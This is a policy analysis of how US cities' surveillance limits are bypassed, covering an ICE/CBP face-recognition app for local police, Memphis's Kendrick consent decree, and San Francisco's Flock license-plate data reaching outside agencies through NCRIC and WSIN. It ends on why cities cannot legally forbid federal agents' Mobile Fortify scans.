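The federal agency Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had put a very similar app, Mobile Identify, in Google's app store on October 30, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial-recognition mobile app for state/local law enforcement* (2025). The app had disappeared from the store by December 5.

404 Media thinks Mobile Identify and the Task Force Module are probably the same app, and the evidence is good. CBP developed both, and both give the officer a reference number for contacting ICE. Biometric Update's *CBP expands mobile facial recognition to local police through new app* reported that the store listing called Mobile Identify "The 287 TFM app," and the privacy form uses "TFM" for Task Force Module. No official has confirmed the connection. Biometric Update later suggested that the module was instead Mobile Fortify,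 the app federal agents use, but NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* found it unclear whether the two even share the same technology.

### How many agencies have the app

News reports give several figures for the app's reach, all of them counts of potential users. 404 Media wrote in early June 2026 that 1,220 agencies took part in the Task Force Model, and NPR put the number at about 1,300 two weeks later. Both outlets counted agencies with agreements. ICE has not published a list of agencies that have the app.

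The number of potential users has kept growing. ICE's counter showed 522 Task Force Model agencies on September 25, 2025, when its privacy office approved the form, and 2,067 on December 1, 2026, according to Ramm. These figures give little indication of how many officers could scan a face, because an agency may deputize one officer or hundreds.

It is not certain that any local officer has used the app on the street. According to NPR's headline, some police have access, and the form's launch date of September 24, 2025, suggests the same. But the form also described the project as still in development when ICE approved it the next day. The store listing is better evidence that CBP released a version, though it does not show that anyone scanned a face with it. DHS would not tell NPR how police use the app. Ramm searched news reports and court records and found no account of a scan by a local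 officer.

### ICE agreements around cities with bans

City police in the best-known ban cities do not appear to have 287(g) agreements. AI Analytics' *The 287(g) Wave* (2026), a compilation of ICE's records from July 2026, lists none for the police in New Orleans, Minneapolis or Jackson, Mississippi. It lists none anywhere in California, Oregon, Maine or Washington State, so police in San Francisco and both Portlands had none. The only agreement in Massachusetts covered the state's prisons, so police in Boston and Northampton had none. Wisconsin's agreements covered only jail programs, so no Madison officer had ICE's street powers. Hundreds of agencies have signed agreements since July, so some of this may have changed.

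Several state agencies, however, have signed agreements. The Louisiana State Police, which has a unit patrolling New Orleans, signed a Task Force Model agreement in May 2025. So did the state's fire marshal, its alcohol and tobacco regulator and its wildlife department. Mississippi's Department of Public Safety, whose Capitol Police patrol part of Jackson, signed in December 2025. ILRC reports that the Texas Department of Public Safety also signed agreements covering some of its state police, who can work in Austin.

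Axios' *Louisiana among more cooperative states for immigration enforcement* (2025) reported that existing agreements generally barred New Orleans police and the city's sheriff from cooperating with ICE. Police in two suburbs, Kenner and Gretna, have Task Force Model agreements, but ICE's template limits the powers granted to the signing agency's jurisdiction. A Gretna officer therefore could not rely on the agreement to scan faces in the French Quarter, although a state trooper could, because the State Police's jurisdiction includes New Orleans.

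If a trooper used the app in New Orleans, no city employee would need to own, run or request anything, so the city council's laws on its own police would not apply, whatever their wording. If state law allowed it, the council could still forbid its officers to hold someone so that the trooper could scan the person's face. Some states require local agencies to cooperate with ICE, and others forbid it.

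### Conditions on terrorism task forces

Cities were arguing over officers they lent to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces long before any city banned face recognition. These task forces investigate terrorism under federal rules and with classified information, so a mayor or police chief may be responsible for an officer whose work they cannot fully see.

In 2011 the ACLU and others disclosed a 2007 agreement between San Francisco's police and the FBI, raising fears that city officers on the FBI's task force would follow looser federal rules on watching political and religious groups. The city's Board of Supervisors responded in 2012 with an ordinance requiring those officers to follow city policies and California law. It also called for public discussion of future agreements and yearly reports on the city's role. The police department suspended its participation in the task force in February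 2017.

Portland, Oregon, has withdrawn twice from the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force. It first left in 2005, after the FBI refused to give Mayor Tom Potter the security clearance he wanted to oversee the city's officers. The city later resumed limited cooperation, rejoined fully in 2015 and voted 3 to 2 to withdraw again in February 2019. Supporters of withdrawal worried that officers might break Oregon's law against collecting information on people's political or religious views without suspicion of a crime.

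Withdrawing from the task force solves the problem of divided loyalty, since city officers no longer take orders from the FBI. The FBI can still operate in the city, and the police can still help it with particular cases. But a city with no one on the task force may hear about a threat later, and it loses an officer who could object from inside. San Francisco's conditions were meant to preserve these benefits, but they depended on officers reporting accurately about work that the public could not see.

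San Diego took the opposite approach. Its 2022 oversight ordinance requires approval for surveillance technology, but the council exempted police officers assigned to federal task forces. The police argued for room for joint investigations, which may depend on tools the federal government will not let a city describe publicly. That is a fair reason to excuse a city from publishing a report on a classified federal tool, but a weak one for exempting the officer, who could bring federal technology to an ordinary local case.

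A narrower exemption could cover only tools that a federal agency owns, and only while a local officer uses them in a federal investigation. The officer would still need approval to use the city's cameras or plate readers for the task force. If the police had to report a yearly total, without naming cases or equipment, the council would at least know how often officers used federal tools.

Cities can sometimes change federal practice by refusing to lend officers. Atlanta's police chief withdrew officers from federal task forces in 2019 because federal rules kept them from wearing body cameras. The Justice Department began a body camera pilot program for task force officers that November and adopted a formal policy in October 2020, according to DHS (2021). Other cities also objected, so Atlanta's withdrawal alone may not explain the change. But the federal government relies on local officers,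 which gives cities some bargaining power.

### The 1978 Memphis consent decree

Memphis has the oldest and broadest rule against passing forbidden surveillance to someone else. It comes from a consent decree, a settlement enforced as a court order. In the 1960s and 1970s, the city's police gathered intelligence on civil rights and antiwar activists they did not suspect of crimes. When the practice came to light in 1976, the mayor tried to burn the records, according to the magazine Reason.

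According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kendrick v. Chandler*, the ACLU of Western Tennessee and two residents sued the police that September. The case ended two years later in the Kendrick decree, which prohibited "political intelligence." The term covered collecting, filing, storing or sharing information about people's beliefs, associations or other use of their First Amendment rights. The police could still investigate crimes, but they needed approval from the head of the department for any investigation that might interfere with those rights.

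The drafters also foresaw that the police might turn to others for prohibited work. A section on joint operations barred the city from encouraging, hiring or cooperating with any other agency or person to do what the decree prohibited. The city also could not delegate such work or do it at another agency's request. The section covered local, state, federal and private bodies.

The Memphis section goes well beyond Boston's request clause. If an FBI agent asked a Memphis officer for video of a peaceful march to identify the marchers because of their politics, the section would apply because the officer would be cooperating in prohibited surveillance. Boston's clause concerns searches that the city requests, and this request would come from the FBI. If the agent instead sent the officer a list of the marchers' names, the ban on political intelligence would stop the police from filing it, even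 if no one in Memphis had asked for it.

The decree is also narrower than a face recognition ban because it restricts the purpose of surveillance rather than the technology. It would not stop a Memphis detective from asking the FBI to run a face search for a robbery suspect.

### The 2018 ruling and later changes

The police returned to political surveillance despite the decree. In 2017 activists sued after learning that the city kept a list of people who needed a police escort in City Hall, and the ACLU of Tennessee joined the case that March. After a trial, Judge Jon McCalla ruled in October 2018 that the city had violated the decree in several ways. Officers had used a fake Facebook account in the name of "Bob Smith" to access activists' posts. The police had also recorded who attended protests and shared information about activists with others outside law enforcement.

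The judge found that the department had failed to make its officers familiar with the decree and that its approval process for investigations touching on political activity was inadequate. The main violations concerned the department's own actions, so the case did not show how well the section on joint operations works. But it showed that a strong rule can fall out of use when few officers know about it, as San Francisco's late training on its ban also suggests.

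In December 2018 McCalla appointed a team under Edward Stanton to monitor the city's compliance. The city had already asked him to modify the decree, arguing that a 1978 text did not suit modern policing. After a hearing in June 2020, he modified the decree that September but left it in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Blanchard et al v. City Of Memphis, Tennessee* (2020).

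Outside supervision may now be ending. ACLU of Tennessee's *The Kendrick Consent Decree* says that in January 2025 the court approved a plan to hand compliance work to the police department's own legal advisers and experts, in a phase expected to last 18 to 24 months. If that phase began with the court's approval, it should end by about January 2027. The ACLU of Tennessee can still ask the court to enforce the decree.

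### The federal task force in Memphis

In September 2025 President Trump created the Memphis Safe Task Force by an order that told it to coordinate closely with others. The task force brought federal agents and National Guard troops to the city. In a letter to the mayor and police chief, the ACLU of Tennessee (2025) warned that the decree still applied and argued that the federal presence made strict compliance "more critical than ever." It also maintains that the police cannot use federal partnerships to get around the decree.

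The 1978 consent decree still applies to a Memphis officer who joins a federal patrol, because the officer remains a city employee and the city agreed to limits on working with federal agencies. But the federal government was not a party to the settlement, so the decree does not prohibit a federal agent from photographing protesters and running their faces through a federal database without the city's help.

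In a May 2026 complaint published by the ACLU (2026), four people who record the task force's work allege that its agents harassed and intimidated them. They base their case on the First Amendment, which binds the federal government directly. But the decree would help them only if Memphis officials had taken part.

Another dispute arose from a "No Kings" protest in Memphis on March 28, 2026, which thousands of people attended and where city police used pepper spray and made arrests. The ACLU of Tennessee asked Stanton to investigate (*No Kings Memphis and the Kendrick Consent Decree*, 2026) and later filed a motion accusing the city of violating the decree. A ruling could show how strictly the court will enforce the decree, but it may not settle what Memphis police can share with federal agents, because the allegations concern force at a protest.

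Other cities can copy the decree's section on joint operations into an ordinance, but a future council could repeal the ordinance by a vote, whereas Memphis must persuade a judge to change the decree. An ordinance would also need someone with a clear right to enforce it, as the ACLU of Tennessee has with the decree.

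## Shared license plate databases and fusion centers

In most of the gaps so far, a city's police get something from outsiders that local law forbids them to produce. License plate readers create a gap in the other direction. The city owns the cameras and may lawfully use them, but it shares the records through a network that police elsewhere can search. The requester, operator, recipient and actor may then all work for governments that the city's laws do not bind.

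### How a shared plate database works

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells license plate readers and the software that searches their records. San Francisco's police paid for their first Flock cameras with a state grant to combat organized retail theft, according to the department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology*, and began installing them in March 2024. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the city had 518 plate readers and other cameras in the system by June 2026.

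An officer can search by plate number or by a description of the car. Redwood City Pulse reported that police in Redwood City, south of San Francisco, told residents the software recognizes a car's make, color, and details such as window stickers and roof racks. Each department has its own database, but one search can cover hundreds of them.

Which databases an officer can search depends on other departments' sharing settings. A department can share with particular agencies or join a larger pool. The largest pool, nationwide lookup, lets police across the country search the data of every department that has joined. Sarah Hamid of EFF told 48 Hills (*Flock keeps spying on us all*, 2026) that the pool includes some federal agencies, though usually not ICE or the border agency CBP.

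Some departments publish their data-sharing settings. Flock Safety's *South San Francisco CA PD*, a web page about the police in a neighboring city, names the outside agencies that can search data from its 37 cameras. It also lists forbidden uses, including immigration enforcement, and requires a "valid reason" for all access. These rules depend on the people searching to follow them, so an officer who gives a false reason can still get a result.

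The software also logs searches and the reasons users enter for them. In San Diego, officers at first had to fill in a "Reason" box that did not ask for a case number, so many entries were vague. The City of San Diego's *Amended ALPR Annual Report* (2025) describes a January 2024 order requiring a case or incident number. Even with this requirement, the log is accurate only if users enter their information honestly.

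### Three routes into a city's data

An outsider can reach a city's plate records by three routes:

- **Access granted openly:** the department decides to share its data with an agency, which then searches under its own name.
- **Access left on by a setting:** outsiders can search because a sharing feature is on, although nobody in charge of the department decided to let them in.
- **Access through an intermediary:** someone with permission to search does so for an agency that has none.

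Departments ordinarily share plate data through open access. San Francisco had opened its data to 319 California agencies by June 2026, according to Zhou. Open access can be unlawful. In 2023 EFF wrote to more than 70 California agencies that it believed were illegally sharing plate data outside the state. Some replied that they were not interested in changing their policies, EFF lawyer Saira Hussain told 48 Hills. One was El Cajon, near San Diego, which the state's attorney general has since sued.

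San Diego is a well-documented example of the second route. Its police had agreed not to give any other agency access to their plate database, but the system started up with the wrong settings. Between December 29, 2023, and January 17, 2024, other California agencies ran 12,914 searches that included San Diego's data, according to the City of San Diego (2025). State law allows California agencies to share with each other, so the mistake broke the city's promise but not the state's ban on sharing with outsiders. The department also accidentally omitted this period from its first annual report. If an oversight ordinance relies on such reports, overseers will miss sharing that the department does not know about or forgets to include.

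An intermediary may be a single officer who runs a search as a favor. Hussain, citing 404 Media, said immigration agents had asked local police to run a plate for them about 4,000 times nationwide. Berkeley police limited outside access to their data after finding three statewide searches of it that mentioned ICE or CBP, according to American Community Media.

A department can find agencies it did not authorize by reading the agency names in its search log. An authorized agency searching on behalf of another is harder to detect because the log lists the authorized agency's name. The department will learn who requested the search only if the person running it recorded that.

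### California's law on plate data

California's SB 34 forbids a public agency to "sell, share, or transfer" license plate reader information except to another public agency, and even then only as other law permits. The statute defines a public agency as the state, a city, a county, or an agency or political subdivision "of the state." This definition implicitly excludes out-of-state and federal agencies, such as a Texas sheriff's office or the FBI.

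EFF's *Immediate Disclosure Request* (2025), a letter written with the ACLU of Northern California, quotes a 2023 bulletin in which the state attorney general's office read the law the same way. The office told California police that they may not share plate data with private entities or with out-of-state or federal agencies. On this reading, the purpose of a search makes no difference, so giving the data to a federal agent looking for a kidnapper is as unlawful as giving it to one looking for an undocumented immigrant.

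California's ban on sharing license plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies can hinder kidnapping investigations, because kidnappers cross state lines. Supporters of the law respond that a city cannot control what happens to the data after it leaves California. A police officer in another state could use it to find someone who had traveled to San Francisco for an abortion, and a federal agency could pass it to ICE. If the law instead allowed searches for certain purposes, the city would also have to trust whatever reason the outside agency gave.

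A second state law, SB 54, often called California's sanctuary law, restricts the use of state and local police resources for immigration enforcement, so whether it applies does depend on the purpose of the search. A California officer who runs a plate for ICE and passes on the result can break both laws, because the search uses police resources for a forbidden purpose and the officer has shared plate data with a federal agency.

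### The 1.6 million searches from outside California

In September 2025 the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that police outside California had searched San Francisco's plate data 1.6 million times. The searches ran from August 2024 to February 2025 and averaged more than 7,000 a day. The reporters found at least 19 marked as related to ICE, according to EFF (2025).

The 1.6 million searches are a measure of how exposed the data was, not how many drivers police found. A nationwide search queries every database in the pool, so an officer in Georgia looking for a car that had never left Atlanta would have added one to San Francisco's total. Most of the searches probably found nothing in San Francisco, but any that found a car would have given an outside agency the time and place a camera recorded it, which is the information SB 34 was meant to keep in California.

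The 19 searches marked "ICE" are a minimum for a different reason. Officers decide what to write in the log, and many write very little. *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (Maxwell, 2026) cites an ACLU analysis of 11.4 million Flock searches, more than 14% of which gave only "investigation" as the reason. The 19 would not include an immigration search logged that way.

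The letter from EFF and the ACLU lists agencies in Georgia, Texas and Massachusetts among those whose requests mentioned ICE. It also lists the California Highway Patrol, which can receive San Francisco's data under state law. Turning off nationwide lookup would have blocked the police in the other three states, but a Highway Patrol officer could still have searched on ICE's behalf.

The San Francisco police reportedly said that agencies outside California could no longer access the department's license plate database. EFF and the ACLU pointed out that the department had not explained how those agencies had gained access, and asked for a full audit and penalties for anyone who shared data illegally. The department's next public disclosure about outside searches came nine months later and concerned a different route of access.

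### The searches that went through NCRIC

On June 17, 2026, Police Chief Derrick Lew told San Francisco's police commission that an audit had found 299 improper searches of the department's license plate data over about a year. All of them came through NCRIC, the fusion center that also ran face searches for the city's police. The department had given NCRIC access to the data, believing that state law allowed it.

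NCRIC had in turn given access "during night hours" to the Western States Information Network (WSIN), according to Mission Local (2026). WSIN, based in Sacramento, supplies police in the western states with intelligence and analysis. It is one of six such centers that Congress funds through the Justice Department. WSIN analysts used NCRIC's access to run searches for about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies.

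A Drug Enforcement Administration agent who wanted to trace a car at night could not search San Francisco's data, but could ask an analyst at the Western States Information Network (WSIN) to do it. When the analyst entered the plate, the software searched San Francisco's database along with many others. San Francisco's log listed the search under the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), which had permission to search the data. The police learned only from further investigation that WSIN analysts had run the searches.

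The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Marshals, the Forest Service and the state police of Idaho and Oregon also asked for searches. Their stated reasons ranged from homicide, kidnapping and the sexual assault of a minor to theft, prostitution and poaching. SB 34 makes no exception for these cases, even though most people would want the police to cooperate in many of them. The inclusion of poaching suggests that the analysts did not reserve the arrangement for emergencies.

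The police said that the analysts had not known California law prohibited this sharing, and that they have since updated their policies. The analysts' ignorance is hard to excuse, because SB 34 had been in force for about ten years and they worked for an organization in California's capital whose job is to share police information.

Each of the searches that reached San Francisco also went to between 531 and 763 other law enforcement agencies, according to Piedmont Exedra. Lew said his department was the only one to have discovered the problem.

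NCRIC's volume of searches may help explain why nobody else noticed. Redwood City Pulse found from the city's log that NCRIC searched Redwood City's database almost 800,000 times in two weeks of January 2025, or nearly 60,000 times a day, in a city of about 80,000 people. No officer could read that many entries, so finding a few hundred improper ones would take software or a search for keywords such as "DEA."

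### What the police and Flock said

The San Francisco police said the 299 searches made up 0.005% of all searches of their data over the period, which implies a total of roughly six million. The share is small mainly because the total is so large, and it would be just as small even if every one of the 299 had led a federal agent to someone's home.

Lew told the police commission that the department could not tell which of the searches had produced a hit, and therefore what information had gone out, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*. Redwood City's data was also searched improperly. Flock told the city's police that it was "highly unlikely" that any of the city's images had gone out, but the police could not check that assessment, according to The Almanac.

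The audit found no search that mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the federal agencies listed. This is good evidence that ICE was not regularly using WSIN to get San Francisco's data. ICE could still have obtained some occasionally, because one federal agency can pass information to another. Mission Local noted that the IRS, which was on the list, had agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE and had sent it the addresses of about 47,000 people. Nobody has shown that the IRS also sent ICE any San Francisco plate data.

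The police also stated that no out-of-state or federal agency had ever had direct access to their Flock system. Flock repeated this claim and extended it to every Flock system in California, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The claim is accurate for the 299 searches, which a WSIN analyst ran for the federal agents, but it is wrong in general because police in Georgia and Texas had searched the database themselves in 2024 and 2025.

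Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, raised this objection at the time. He told Zhou that 3,841 agencies outside California had run more than 1.7 million searches in 2024 and 2025. His total is close to the Standard's. If those searches ended in February 2025, the police audit could not have found them, because it covered only logs from May 1, 2025, onward.

Flock argued that nothing in its system had failed and that the logs had worked as intended, since they let the police find the problem. The company is partly right, because without a log the searches through NCRIC might never have come to light. But the police found them only after about a year, and reporters, not the police, disclosed the much larger number of searches from 2024 and 2025.

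### The Human Rights Commission's findings

San Francisco's Human Rights Commission investigated the outside access and reported in late September 2026 that the police had not broken the city's sanctuary laws, which limit help with immigration enforcement. It also found that the police had not known nationwide lookup was on, according to Mission Local's *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD* (2026). In Maxwell's account, Flock had enabled the feature.

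The first finding does not show that the 1.6 million searches were legal, because a department can obey a sanctuary law and still violate SB 34. SB 34 forbids sharing license plate data with a Georgia police department, even to investigate a stolen truck.

According to the second finding, the searches of 2024 and 2025 came through the second route, access left on by a setting. The finding also answers the question that EFF and the ACLU had asked a year earlier. A department with more than 400 cameras did not know who could search them, and for at least seven months it either did not check its log or did not act on what the log showed. Hamid of EFF told 48 Hills that the software makes it very easy for a department to share data outside its area without realizing it. If she is right, the company that designed the settings shares the blame with the police.

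One of the commission's five recommendations was to give the police direct control over nationwide lookup, so that the company could not turn it on without them.

### San Francisco's new rules

San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie announced new rules for the city's Flock cameras on September 29, 2026. Officers must now link each search to an incident number and give a reason, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026). The police will review the search logs monthly, and the Department of Police Accountability will audit them annually. Lurie also promised to work with state lawmakers on a bill against officers who misuse or improperly share the data.

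News reports differed over how long the police may keep plate records. Mission Local's *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days* (2026) described a cut from one year to 30 days. According to Maxwell's more precise account, the police will remove their data from Flock's platform after 30 days but keep it elsewhere for 12 months, and officers will need approval from police leadership to view anything older than 30 days.

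The police blame a 2023 city ordinance for the 12-month retention period. Solinsky Duryea (2026) points out in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the supervisors passed that ordinance and can change it. Flock has reduced its own standard retention period from 30 days to seven.

Removing the data from Flock after 30 days is probably the most useful of the changes. An outsider who gets into the network by any of the three routes could then see where a car had been over the past month rather than the past year. The monthly reviews could also have exposed the searches through NCRIC much sooner, if reviewers had checked the entries of outside agencies as well as those of San Francisco officers.

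The rules do less to control access. The police have turned off nationwide lookup, but the new policy does not give them the direct control that the commission recommended, according to Maxwell. If Flock enabled nationwide lookup again, the police would again have to notice the change. The department also declined to turn on every available setting that would make its camera use more transparent.

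Requiring an incident number would not have kept out the WSIN analysts either, even if the rule had applied to them. A federal agent investigating a homicide has a case number to give, and that number does not show whether the person receiving the results works for a California agency.

EFF's *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* (2026) argues that the policy will do nothing to prevent actual harm. That goes too far, given the shorter retention period on Flock's platform. EFF's broader objection is to the cameras themselves, because they record every driver and can lead officers to stop innocent people. No rule about outside access would address that objection.

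### Why state law did not prevent the sharing

SB 34 binds the agency that holds the data, but the software does not enforce the law. San Francisco's police could not legally open their database to Georgia, but a single setting opened it without anyone having to ask a lawyer or sign an agreement. California law also requires agencies to protect plate data with reasonable security procedures, according to LegiPlex, but a department that does not know a feature is on has no reason to think its procedures have failed.

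The law applies differently when data passes through an intermediary. The San Francisco police and Flock both treat NCRIC as a California agency, and if they are right, the city could lawfully give it access. The violation came later, when the analysts passed results to agencies outside the state. San Francisco could not see this sharing as it happened, and its only real power was to cut off NCRIC altogether, as Lew did.

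The city's own policy added little protection beyond state law. It lets the police share plate data with "law enforcement partners" on an "as-needed" basis for an investigation, according to Gazetteer SF's *The SFPD technicality that may bring a Flock to your street*. State law limits who those partners can be, but an officer who read only the policy might not realize that federal agents are excluded. The policy would have been clearer if it had named the agencies that may never receive the data. It could also have required any agency with access to promise not to run searches for other agencies or let them use its access.

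Weak enforcement made these problems worse. Departments that told EFF they would not change their policies had little reason to fear consequences, at least until the attorney general sued El Cajon. The law still had some effect. It gave Lew a clear reason to cut off NCRIC and WSIN once he knew about the searches, and by February 2026 Flock said it had disabled nationwide lookup for every agency in California.

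Flock's change closed the second route but not the third. WSIN's analysts ran searches on behalf of outsiders until May 12, 2026, about three months after Flock's announcement. Paul Keith, the police chief in El Cerrito, told KTVU that before users can enter the system, they now see a notice that it is only for California agencies. The notice might help an analyst who does not know the law, but it cannot stop an analyst in Sacramento with a valid login from running a search on behalf of someone in Idaho.

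### Evidence from Washington State and Illinois

Studies of two other states suggest that San Francisco's experience was not unusual. In October 2025 the University of Washington Center for Human Rights published *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, a study of Flock data in Washington State. The researchers obtained search logs and sharing settings from local police through public records requests and checked them for access by immigration agencies.

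Researchers found that immigration agents got license plate data from Washington agencies by three routes, which the researchers called the front, back and side doors. At least eight agencies shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025 (the "front door"). The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorized it (the "back door"). Local officers also ran searches on behalf of immigration agents (the "side door"). These figures are minimums, because the researchers could study only the agencies whose records they obtained, and a search with a vague reason would not have shown up as an immigration search.

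Illinois forbids police to share license plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations. The office of Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 local police agencies and announced the results in August 2025. The office found that Flock had nevertheless given U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data under a pilot program. Flock then paused its pilot programs with federal agencies.

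In both the Illinois case and San Francisco's nationwide lookup, the police owned the data, but the company could open it to others. A council that reviews only what its own police do will miss this, so it also needs to know which settings the company can change without asking.

Neither study can show how common such access is nationwide. Twelve agencies are a small sample, and the Washington researchers looked for immigration searches rather than all outside use. But the San Francisco audit suggests that such access is widespread, since each of the 299 searches also reached hundreds of other agencies. San Francisco seems to be unusual mainly because it found the searches.

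### Cities that ended their contracts

Several local governments near San Francisco have stopped using Flock. Los Altos voted to end its contract in January 2026, and Mountain View did so in February, after its police found that outside agencies had been accessing its data. Santa Cruz also ended its contract after its police chief admitted that out-of-state agencies had searched the city's records, although its council kept the option of returning. KALW reported that Santa Clara County dropped Flock after Mountain View's discovery.

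Larger cities have mostly kept the cameras and tightened their rules. Oakland renewed its contract in December 2025. Richmond paused its cameras that month over federal access to its data, then voted 4 to 3 in March 2026 to turn them back on. San Jose, which has 474 plate readers, cut its storage period from one year to 30 days and now requires more information from outside agencies that request data, according to GovTech. San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*).

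San Francisco's police credit the cameras with helping to bring crime to historic lows. Crime can fall for many reasons, so the drop alone does not show how much the cameras contributed. It also does not show that the police need to share the data with 319 other agencies, since San Francisco detectives can search data from the city's own cameras without sharing it.

When a city ends its contract, its cameras stop making records, which closes all three routes into future ones. Other cities can still record its residents. A Mountain View driver who commutes to San Jose still passes that city's plate readers, and Mountain View's council has no say over who can search those records.

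## Federal agents using their own face recognition in a city

Mountain View could stop its cameras from making records because it had hired the company that ran them. A city has no such contract to end when a federal agent scans a face on its streets. The federal government employs the agent and runs the app and its databases, and the same agent can make the arrest. No city employee fills any of the five roles, so the council would need to pass a law that binds the agent, which the Constitution does not allow.

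### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE and CBP agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet in the field. The app's existence became public in June 2025, when 404 Media reported on a leaked email with instructions for ICE officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes the government's February 2025 privacy analysis of the app.

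The agent photographs the person's face, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, the face-matching system for travelers at airports and borders. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app compares the prints with those in IDENT, the federal government's largest biometric database.

According to the analysis, ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan. Agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship. The government keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years even if they match nothing, so a citizen with no federal record before the stop will have one afterwards.

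Only federal rules limit the Mobile Fortify app. In 2023 DHS, which includes ICE and CBP, issued a directive with department-wide requirements for face recognition, according to Biometric Update. WIRED later found that DHS had removed department-wide limits and dismantled its central privacy reviews before it approved the app.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times. The number of people scanned may be lower, since an agent may scan the same person twice. The figure also does not show how many scans identified the right person.

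### False matches

The best-documented error occurred in Oregon. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that agents scanned a detained woman twice during an immigration raid and that the app returned two different wrong names. The errors became public because a CBP official described the scans in court testimony. Most street stops never lead to testimony, so the number of known errors is only a minimum.

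WIRED's broader criticism was that the app cannot verify who someone is. Like an ordinary police search, it searches a large collection of photos for similar faces, so its result is only a lead.

ICE may treat a face recognition match as far more than a lead. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. If officers follow that rule, a citizen would find it very hard to rebut a false match on the street.

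### Use in cities that restrict face recognition

CBP confirmed to 404 Media in October 2025 that its agents were using Mobile Fortify in the field, while DHS would neither confirm nor deny what tools it had. CBP's statement did not name cities, so evidence that agents used the tool in a particular city has to come from other sources.

The evidence is strongest for Minneapolis, which banned face recognition for its own departments in 2021 and became the center of a large federal immigration operation in the winter of 2025–26. The New York Times reported in January 2026, citing current and former officials, that ICE was using both Mobile Fortify and Clearview AI there. Residents have made more specific allegations in court. One of them, Mubashir Hussen, a US citizen, alleges that agents who seized him in December 2025 tried to identify him from a photo of his face and would not look at his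 identification.

Nicole Cleland, who had been following agents near Minneapolis, said in a court declaration that one of them addressed her by name and told her he had face recognition. Three days later the government withdrew her membership in Global Entry, a program that speeds travelers through border checks. If she reports the agent's remark correctly, it is fairly good evidence that he had face recognition. His knowing her name proves little, because a license plate can also lead to a name, and NPR found that observers in Minnesota and Maine had seen agents photograph plates as well as faces.

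It is at least technically possible for watching ICE to lead to trouble at the border. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's screening system. The administration denies keeping a database of protesters.

The official admission for Portland, Oregon, is less specific. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that his department had used face recognition on protesters. It had found that some people at protests outside a detention center in Newark, New Jersey, had also been at protests in Oregon. Mullin's statement, as NPR reported it, did not mention Portland or Mobile Fortify. The department could have run recorded video through other software, such as Clearview AI, with which ICE signed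 a contract in September 2025. Portland's ICE building has drawn some of the state's largest protests, so at least some of the photos were likely taken there.

The evidence that federal agents used the app in New Orleans is indirect. Border Patrol agents led the operation that began there in December 2025, and their parent agency, CBP, has confirmed using the app, so some of them probably used it in the city. But neither CBP's confirmation nor Mullin's testimony mentions New Orleans, and the known federal use of Project NOLA's private cameras is separate from any use of the app.

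### Why a city cannot forbid the scans

The constitutional argument starts with a city's power, within the limits of state law, to direct its employees, manage its property and decide how to spend its money. Every ban on police face recognition rests on this power. A federal agent on a public sidewalk is not a city employee and needs no city money, so to restrict the agent's use of face recognition, the council would have to rely on its general power to regulate conduct within its borders.

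A city's power to regulate face recognition does not extend to federal operations. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the Bank of the United States and held that states may not "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operations of valid federal laws. This rule, now called intergovernmental immunity, also applies to cities because they get their powers from the states.

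The Court restated the rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for federal contractors' workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, but had not applied the same rule to other employers in the state. The justices unanimously held the law invalid because it singled out the federal government and its contractors for worse treatment. A state law can therefore be invalid either for regulating the federal government directly or for discriminating against it.

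A Minneapolis ordinance making it an offense for an ICE agent to use Mobile Fortify would fail on both grounds. Banning everyone from scanning faces on the city's streets, to avoid the charge of discrimination, probably wouldn't work either under *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920). Maryland had convicted a postal employee of driving a mail truck without the license the state required of all drivers. The Court overturned the conviction because the state could not set qualifications for a federal employee's work. It suggested that a city could still apply general rules that affected the work only incidentally, such as how to turn at a street corner. An ICE agent must therefore normally obey traffic laws on the way to a stop, but a rule on how the agent may identify people would regulate the federal work itself.

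Federal agents' immunity from state and local law protects only lawful federal work. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court shielded a deputy marshal from a state murder charge because he had done what federal law authorized and no more than was necessary and proper. An agent who goes beyond that can lose the protection. But federal law, not a city ordinance, determines whether face scans exceed ICE's authority. The city would have to persuade a judge that the scans violate the Constitution or a federal statute, and if it could do that, it would have little need for the ordinance.

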